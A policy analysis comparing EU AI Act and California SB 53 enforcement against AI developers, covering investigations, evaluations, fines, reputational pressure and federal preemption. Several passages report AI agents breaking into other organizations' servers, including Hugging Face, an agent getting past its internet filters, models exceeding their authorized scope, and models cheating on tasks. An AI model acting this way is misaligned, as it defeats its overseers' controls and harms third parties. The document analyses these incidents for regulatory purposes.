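The European Commission can test a developer's model itself, require the developer to withdraw it from the European market and fine the company, all without first getting a court's approval. California's Attorney General must go to court to get an order or a penalty, and SB 53 gives him no power to test a model. The Commission has held these powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. By 4 December it had sent developers requests for information, but it had not fined any of them or restricted any model under the AI Act.

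### What a company gains by signing the Code

Independent experts drafted the voluntary Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant only for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing the code doesn't exempt a company from the act (Arab48, 2026, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*).

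Articles 53 and 55 of the act allow a provider to rely on the Code until official European technical standards exist. A provider that follows such a standard will be legally presumed to comply, but one that follows the Code is not, so the Commission can still find a signatory in breach. The main benefit of signing is that the provider knows what the Commission will check. The Commission must also consider a provider's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

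Companies that haven't signed the Code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested that they compare their own measures with the Code and explain any gaps. It also warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, since officials would know less about how those companies worked.

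The Commission's published list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. A company can also sign part of the Code, as xAI did in 2025. It signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to prove another way that it met the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. Either company could change its position, so anyone relying on this should check the current list.

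There is little evidence yet that signing makes companies more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on a 100-point scale for how much they disclosed, and signatories did only slightly better than the others. Most of the difference came from disclosures about how people may use the models. The index predates the Commission's enforcement powers, and companies willing to sign may have been more open to begin with.

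### Requests for information

An investigation usually starts with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission may ask a provider for the documents that the act requires it to keep, or for anything else needed to assess compliance, and it doesn't have to suspect a violation first. A scientific panel of 60 experts that advises the Commission can also ask it to send a request.

The provider's main protection at this stage is that a request for information must be clear. It must state its legal basis, purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to *Article 91*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the act. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand, but does not have to.

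A poor answer to a regulator is riskier in the EU than in California. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that, under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request or for answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly. If OpenAI answered a Commission request the way California alleges it answered the state's subpoenas, the answer itself could be a violation.

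It is less clear whether a company must answer the first letter. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office headed its first requests "Simple request for information". Under the act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq describes the requests to model providers as legally binding, but Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine a company for not replying. Article 101 itself does not distinguish between first and second requests. If Euractiv is right, a company could gain some time by not replying, but it would draw attention to itself.

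### Evaluations of a model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and a provider that refuses access can be fined (European Commission, *Article 92*).

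The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lets evaluators ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, including the source code, the model weights and the computers that run the model. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could see which tests they were running and prepare its next model for them.

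The Commission sends the provider a decision specifying the access required and the time limit. The provider can object to an expert who is not independent, and the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer hires its own auditor. The European rule reduces the risk that an evaluator will favor the developer, but it may make it harder to use the outside laboratories that know these models best, because developers are often their clients.

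### Measures against a model

*Article 93* says that the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The first measure does not help much with safety because it covers only Articles 53 and 54. Article 53 deals with documentation and copyright, and Article 54 requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU. The duties to evaluate a model and reduce its risks are in Article 55. The Commission must therefore use the second measure to request a safeguard, and it can do so only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.

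The text does not require an evaluation before a recall, although a recall is far more drastic than a safeguard. A provider would probably argue that a recall without an evaluation is disproportionate, and the Commission would need strong reasons to convince a court otherwise.

These measures are also requests. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it, but Article 93 does not let officials switch the model off themselves. The new implementing regulation gives the Commission more power in urgent cases that risk serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission may then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show one.

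This is the closest the EU comes to the power that let California's Department of Motor Vehicles immediately take Waymo's cars off freeways. It may be open to challenge, because an implementing regulation can only give effect to the act, and Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures. The Commission could answer that the power to recall a model must include the power to stop its sale temporarily. No court has considered the question.

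Before the Commission takes a measure, it must give its reasons and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond, though it can skip this step in an emergency. A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments, which the Commission can accept and make binding, ending the matter.

### Fines and review by a court

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking its duties under the act, mishandling a request for information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a requested measure. It must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. SB 53 has no such condition, so a developer that made an honest mistake despite taking care would have a better defence in Europe.

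A company also has more procedural rights before a fine than at any earlier stage. The Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can then see the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the evidence in full, but not the Commission's internal papers.

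The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. This period pauses while the EU courts review the Commission's decision, so a company can't escape a fine by prolonging the litigation.

A provider usually has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision, and can appeal the court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The decision stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. Judges check that the Commission had the power to act, followed the procedure and did not make a clear error, but they tend to defer to it on technical matters. They have more freedom over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase. A provider probably can't challenge a letter that doesn't oblige it to do anything, because the letter has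 no legal effect to annul.

Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extra time makes little difference to the most capable models, because developers replace them quickly. GPT-5, for example, does not qualify because OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to both Mätzler and Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on the 26th. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes that the AI Office had been very cooperative in its supervision until it sent the requests.

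The Commission sent one set of requests to developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers prevented people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. The other set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

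OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided some documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November, the office sent them further questions about the summer's incidents, which included break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organizations. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which had happened in Europe.

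Virkkunen said that the companies had reported such incidents to the AI Office, as the act requires, whereas officials in California had said that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. But she admitted that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A broader duty to report also doesn't help when a developer hasn't noticed an incident, and Virkkunen said that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

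OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

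The Commission has moved more slowly than California in this case, despite its greater powers. California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the Commission will open proceedings five or six months after the attack, and a decision could take much longer. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission began investigating the social network X in December 2023 and first fined it two years later.

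### Whether the act covers tests before release

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market, and any case about the summer's incidents will have to deal with that exemption. Constantin reports that lawyers told Euronews it puts the developers' tests beyond the Commission's reach.

The argument is strong for a model that nobody outside the company has used. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which is the kind of activity the exemption describes. Legislators included the exemption because they did not want to regulate every laboratory experiment.

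The Commission's best answer is Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The word "development" would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. The Commission could also argue that a test stopped being laboratory work once the agents were inside another company's servers, although the developers did not intend to test them there.

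The result may differ by model. The exemption ends when a provider places a model on the market, so a company can't easily rely on it for tests of a model it already sells in Europe. The Commission's question about which models were involved is therefore important.

### If a signatory skips a promised evaluation

Suppose a large developer has signed the Code and promised in its framework to test every model for the ability to help build a biological weapon. On 1 March 2027 it releases a model in Europe and California without running the test.

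| Step | European Commission | California |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the gap | The AI Office receives a report on the model and can compare it with the framework | The developer publishes a transparency report, but SB 53 does not make any official responsible for reading it |
| Getting the records | A request under Article 91, with a possible fine for a false or incomplete answer | A subpoena, which the state must ask a court to enforce if the company refuses |
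| Testing the model | The AI Office or its experts run the missing test, with access to the weights if needed | No such power under SB 53 |
| Stopping the release | A request to restrict or withdraw the model, or an interim order if the danger is urgent | A request to a court for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law |
| Punishing the company | The Commission sets a fine of up to 3% of turnover | A court sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

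A false report would defeat the first step in both the EU and the American states, unless an insider used the AI Office's whistleblower tool. After that step, the Commission has an advantage over the states because it can routinely ask every signatory for its raw test results.

California has the simpler legal case, because breaking the promise is itself a violation of SB 53. The Commission can't fine a company just for breaking its framework or the Code. It must show that the company violated Article 55 by failing to evaluate the model properly. The broken promise is good evidence of that, since the company had itself decided the test was necessary. But the company could argue that its other tests covered the same risk, and the Commission would need experts to answer that argument.

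If the framework had never mentioned biological risk, California would probably have no case. The Commission's case would hardly change, because Article 55 would still require the provider to assess that risk.

If the Commission orders the model off the market, the company, not the Commission, has to go to court. The company must ask judges in Luxembourg to suspend the order, and it loses European sales while it waits.

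That advantage depends on the Commission acting quickly. On 9 November 2026, eleven weeks after sending its first requests, it was still analysing the replies. At that pace, if officials noticed the missing test a week after the release, they would still be reading the company's answers in late May, when the model had been in use for nearly three months. They could run the test themselves sooner only if they quickly decided that the answers were inadequate.

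### What the Commission cannot easily reach

The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place a model on the European market. A model that an American developer uses only internally may never count as placed on that market, however dangerous it is. California's law covers this case better, because Cal OES receives regular summaries of the risks of internal use.

The Commission had trouble getting access to models before its powers began. By May 2026 it had met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, without being able to test it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model, while the EU depended on companies volunteering access. OpenAI had offered access to its own cybersecurity model. The Commission can now demand access,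 but only to models that the AI Act covers, and Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners.

The Commission also needs a secure place to test models. It is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If officials copied a dangerous model's weights and a hacker stole them, the investigation would have caused the kind of harm the act is meant to prevent. Officials could avoid this by testing the model on the developer's computers, but they would then have to trust the developer's equipment.

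Staffing is another constraint. The AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, compared with the ten positions that California's Governor proposed for SB 53. But many of those employees work on research funding and industrial policy, and the office supervises general-purpose models from every country. It also has to check how companies comply with copyright rules, which SB 53 doesn't cover.

American political pressure may matter more than any of this. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects a formal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension. The Commission has kept enforcing other laws despite the pressure, and in July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. But the Commission could decide that binding commitments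 from an AI developer would achieve most of what a fine would, with less risk of a trade dispute.

A developer can also keep a model out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with a version of its Llama model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Withholding a model takes it largely out of the Commission's reach. It also deprives European customers of the model, which puts political pressure on the Commission to relax its demands. But keeping a model out of Europe doesn't protect Europeans from it, since an agent running in California can attack a server in Paris.

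But leaving a large market is expensive, and rivals would gladly take the customers. A developer might accept that loss to avoid handing over its model weights or redesigning its research, but it would make little sense to leave over a safety test that delays a release by a day.

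## Does reputation do the work that fines do not?

A fine of $1 million is too small to worry OpenAI, and the European Commission may take years to impose a larger one. Much of the case for disclosure-only laws therefore depends on reputation. If a developer has to publish its safety plan, people who dislike the plan can stop buying from the company, investing in it or working for it.

### How disclosure is supposed to change a company

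Reputational pressure works only if someone reads the developer's disclosure, understands it, and compares it with other developers' plans or with what the developer did. Customers, investors, employees or legislators must then act on the comparison, and their response must harm the developer more than improving its behavior would.

Suppose again that a developer skips a promised biological-weapons test. Few customers will read its framework, and fewer will know whether the tests it lists are any good. If the transparency report falsely implies that the test took place, even an expert reader has nothing to check it against. Customers who learn the truth may stay anyway, and new ones may replace those who leave.

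Reputational pressure fails if any step fails, so moderate odds at each step give poor odds overall. If reading, understanding, comparing, acting and harming the company each had an independent 70% chance of success, all five would succeed only about 17% of the time.

Most people don't need to read the documents if a journalist or watchdog group does it for them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that legislators write disclosure rules with such intermediaries in mind. The Midas Project acted as one in February 2026, when it compared OpenAI's framework with the GPT-5.3-Codex system card.

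### Restaurants, factories and supply chains

Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known success story for disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade to post at the entrance. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared inspection scores and revenue before and after the change, and across cities in the county that made posting compulsory at different times. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hygiene scores improved, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

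The health result has not held up. In 2019, Stanford law professor Daniel Ho and two colleagues re-examined it using more years of hospital data. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began, so illness would have fallen anyway. Illness fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Customers may well have responded to the grades, but there is no good evidence that the grades made anyone healthier.

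The US Toxics Release Inventory has required factories to report their releases of listed chemicals since the late 1980s. James Hamilton (1995) found that investors reacted when the government first published the figures in 1989. The more than 400 publicly traded companies he studied lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

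Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, though stricter air-pollution law probably accounts for some of the drop. The factories also supplied the figures themselves. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared these figures with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show the large reductions that companies reported.

The United Kingdom's Modern Slavery Act 2015 is a much weaker case. It requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they are doing to keep forced labour out of their supply chains. A company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. The government can ask a court to order a missing statement, but the act sets no fine. In 2019, an independent review for the government estimated that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all and recommended that officials draw up a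 list of those companies.

Even a familiar, standardized label can be unreliable if nobody checks it. Shen and colleagues give the example of American nutrition labels. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

A safety framework is more like a company's modern slavery statement than a restaurant's hygiene grade. It is a long text in the company's own words, with no common scale, and most readers cannot tell a good one from a bad one. SB 53 is stronger than Britain's Modern Slavery Act because it covers a handful of well-known companies, requires them to address ten topics and penalizes false statements. But unlike the Toxics Release Inventory, it doesn't produce a number that investors can compare across companies.

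### What the indices show about AI developers

Several groups have tried to provide the missing comparison by scoring developers. For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues checked which of 100 kinds of information each of 13 companies disclosed, from the sources of its training data to its protection of whistleblowers. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers searched public documents for the other six. Two team members scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then reply and disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

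The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 55 of the 100 questions were new and only nine had stayed the same. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The number of companies willing to submit a report also fell, from 14 to seven.

In Wan and colleagues' study, companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored 11.2 points higher for openness on average than those that had not, but this doesn't show that signing made them more open. The EU published the Code when the study was half finished, and Wan and colleagues believe it had no effect on the scores. One of the study's leaders had helped write the Code, so he had no obvious reason to play down its influence. The gap also depends heavily on single companies. It shrinks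 to about 4 points without IBM, which signed and scored 95, and grows to about 19 without AI21 Labs, which did not sign and scored 66.

The index offers some evidence that customers can make companies more open. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products and so have reason to ask questions. But the best-known frontier developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published pre-release risk tests when they released their models.

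The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' safety practices and is openly meant to create "reputational pressure". Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. One of the experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
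|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Of the eight companies graded both times, only Meta improved, and four got worse. The experts used evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face attack or anything developers did after it.

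Being graded makes some companies disclose more. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the institute's survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. But a company can also ignore its grade. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the 2026 survey, and NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral dismissed its last place, saying the index did not suit its approach to developing models.

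Legal duties seem to have done more than grades to get companies to write safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. During the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

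Newer rankings test the models instead of the paperwork. The safety company Gray Swan measures how often models cheat on tasks, among other things. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A business choosing between models can easily use figures like these. But they don't measure whether a developer followed its framework, so a company could score well even after skipping a test it had promised.

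### Three reasons disclosure can fail

Shen and colleagues argue that AI disclosure rules often rest on three mistakes. They write about training data, but each mistake has a counterpart in safety disclosure.

Legislators may require information that does not serve their purpose. A writer who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book learns little from a general summary of the training data. Similarly, readers can't judge whether a developer's tests are adequate from a framework that describes how it "approaches" testing.

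They may also assume that companies will disclose accurately without anyone checking. Honest disclosure can even be riskier than concealment if a company faces a small penalty for hiding something and a large lawsuit for revealing it. California's suit against OpenAI creates the same problem for safety disclosures.

The third mistake is to assume that information will change behaviour. Buyers can't punish a bad practice if every supplier follows it. A customer who left OpenAI for the highest-graded company in the AI Safety Index would move from a C to a C+. Companies can also change the label instead of the product. When American law required food makers to declare sesame, some declared more of it, since they were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting.

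These objections apply most strongly to disclosure aimed at the general public, and less when expert readers use the documents or a prosecutor compares them with internal records.

### What the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint cost OpenAI

The February complaint is a fair test of whether reputational pressure works without government action. The accusation was specific, the documents were public, and the national press covered it. No customer or investor is known to have left OpenAI because of it. OpenAI kept the model on sale and did not announce a rewrite of the disputed framework until August, after the Hugging Face attack.

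A small loss is hard to rule out. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so nobody can repeat Hamilton's study of share prices for OpenAI. Its revenue might have grown faster without the complaint, and some customers may have asked for assurances in private. But a loss too small to notice in a business of OpenAI's size is unlikely to change how the company writes or follows its next framework.

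Even the attack had no clear effect on sales. In October OpenAI gave a lower revenue run rate than investors had heard a month earlier, but nobody has shown that customers left over safety concerns.

Reputational damage may become easier to measure. The commentator Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic was due to go public on the day he published. Once its shares trade, researchers can check whether the price falls when someone accuses the company of breaking its safety plan. Google and Meta have been listed for years, but they earn so much from other businesses that the effect of an AI safety complaint would probably be hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in their share prices.

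### Why OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI reacted far more strongly to the attack than to the complaint. In August it paused some internal work on Astra, and for two weeks it stopped the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It published a technical report on the attack, as did METR and Redwood Research. On 25 September it announced a wider pause in training its most capable models. Three days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

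Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes OpenAI as saying that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Those delays could easily have cost more than any likely fine under SB 53.

Concern for reputation probably explains why OpenAI went public better than it explains the pauses. OpenAI disclosed its role the day after discovering it, even though California officials did not consider a report compulsory. Hugging Face had already announced the breach, so OpenAI risked looking much worse if someone else identified its agents first. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would have had reason to say less.

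The prospect of legal action may still have influenced the pauses. California did not serve its subpoena until 30 September, but legislators had held a hearing in August and the FTC was already investigating the industry. A company that expects a lawsuit benefits from fixing the problem first, because a judge then has less reason to order changes.

OpenAI also had safety reasons to stop. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said the September pause came after an agent in training got past its internet filters on the 20th. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the agents' probing of US government websites during the summer. If OpenAI's account is right, its staff had just seen a control fail and might have stopped the training even if nobody outside had known. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level, which SB 53 may have made legally binding, was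 another reason to pause work on Astra.

OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra simply because it was a bad product for customers. A business that lets an agent use its computer systems does not want the agent to exceed its instructions. Investors may also have influenced the decision. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that OpenAI's request for stricter rules could help it show investors, as well as regulators, that it took safety seriously.

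The public record doesn't show exactly how much each of these pressures contributed to the pauses. All of them were reasons to pause, and only OpenAI's internal papers could show which ones executives discussed. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will bear large costs after a serious public incident, but weak evidence that reputation alone would make it do so.

The pauses were also short. The wider September pause ended on 1 October, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi. OpenAI may have fixed the problems by then, but it also had a strong commercial reason not to wait, because Anthropic and Google were releasing new models.

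### Whether employees are the audience that matters most

Employees are better placed than customers to make disclosure effective. They can understand a safety framework, and many know whether the company follows it. They are also hard to replace. A developer that loses a respected research team may lose months of progress, and the team may join a competitor.

Workers at AI companies have used this influence before. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within five days.

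The OpenAI case shows how powerful employees can be, but OpenAI's staff used that power to restore a chief executive whose board had said it no longer trusted him. Many also owned equity that would have become worthless if the company had collapsed. Employees with a financial stake in faster growth will not always press for caution. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic with a public warning in September, has pledged to donate his equity, but few of his former colleagues are likely to do the same.

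Google's concession did not last either. The Future of Life Institute counts Google DeepMind among the companies that once banned military uses of their AI and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Employees had won the policy change but could not keep it once competitors sought the same defence contracts.

In 2026, employees of AI developers applied the same kind of pressure with an open letter on pacing AI. Such a letter puts little pressure on a company unless the company expects the signatories to leave, refuse work or persuade others to act. Its main value may be to show worried employees how many colleagues agree with them, which makes collective action easier. It can also give executives who already want to slow down a reason to do so.

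Companies can weaken pressure from employees by dismissing critics or letting them resign. A safety researcher who leaves in protest attracts attention once, and the company then has one fewer internal critic. That is a good reason to treat employees as the most important audience only where the law also protects them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, whatever the reason, may have made others less willing to speak.

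### How far reputation can replace fines

The main advantage of reputational pressure is speed. OpenAI had explained its role in the attack, paused training and published a technical report before the end of August. California did not sue until November, and the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December. Public criticism also doesn't depend on statutory definitions. People could ask why OpenAI had failed to contain the agents without first proving that the agents' conduct met SB 53's test for deception.

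Competition can also raise standards. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since allowed "at least some form" of embedded evaluators and that Amodei has published a second essay describing further steps Anthropic has taken on its own. Both companies acted without a court order, and each could cite the other as proof that the measure was feasible.

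If a developer ignores public anger over an incident, legislators may later pass stricter laws. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, began with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's Greg Brockman. But by October 2026 it was struggling and had reported no new donations for a quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

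But reputation works mainly on events that people can see. The company that spent heavily after the Hugging Face attack had disputed the February complaint and carried on. The attack's victim announced it, but a developer can keep a skipped biological-weapons test secret, and there is no victim until someone misuses the model. Fines are meant to deter this kind of hidden breach, and the public is no better at finding one than the Attorney General is.

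Bad publicity can also hurt the wrong company. A developer that searches its logs and reports what it finds will get worse press than one that never looks. Customers might eventually trust the more open company, but a developer about to sell shares or launch a model may not want to wait. Compulsory reporting helps because it applies to both companies.

California limits the effect of reputation by anonymizing its yearly summary of incidents, so customers and investors will not know which developer had the most incidents or reported them late. The state could strengthen that effect by naming the companies once they have fixed the underlying flaws, and by publishing a standard table of which promised tests each developer ran and when. A false table entry about a catastrophic-risk test would also be much easier to prove than a misleading paragraph in a transparency report.

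## Could Congress or the courts take these powers away?

Congress could override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 with a federal statute, and a court could strike down parts of them for forcing companies to speak. Neither is known to have happened by early December 2026, but both possibilities may already affect how willing attorneys general are to use these laws.

### Why an executive order is not enough

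Under the US Constitution, federal statutes override conflicting state laws. An executive order is only the president's instruction to federal officials, so it can't override a state law unless Congress has given the president that power.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, which told the US Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

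The task force still has to persuade a judge. It could argue that a state law unduly burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal law. Neither argument looks strong against SB 53. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a commerce challenge to California's rules on how farmers in other states raise pigs for pork sold in California. Congress has also passed no frontier-safety statute for SB 53 to conflict with. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives an agency's view and does not bind a court.

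The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's act, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled. Neither is known to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Federal pressure can also work without a lawsuit. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill much like SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, has since unseated a state senator and plans to reintroduce the bill.

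### What the federal bills would leave to the states

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have frozen some state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the freeze could displace all three frontier laws. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court.

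In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewrite, but not the full text.

| Version | What states could no longer enforce | What they would keep |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | For three years, laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | Laws on what happens once a model is deployed; probably general consumer-protection law |
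| July bill | "New substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, with no end date | Generally applicable laws; rules for those who deploy or use AI; protections for minors; rules on the state's own use of AI |
| November outline | Frontier laws weaker than the federal act | Frontier laws that protect the public more than the federal act does |

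The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes the wording of the June draft. The July wording comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), where the meaning of "new" could be disputed. California might argue that SB 53's duties are not new, because developers have been subject to them since January 2026. A developer would answer that the bill stops states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. It could also cite the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets.

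SB 53's whistleblower chapter would probably survive the July bill, since none of the three subjects covers what employees report. The ban on false statements is less certain to survive, because a developer could argue that it is a rule about disclosure.

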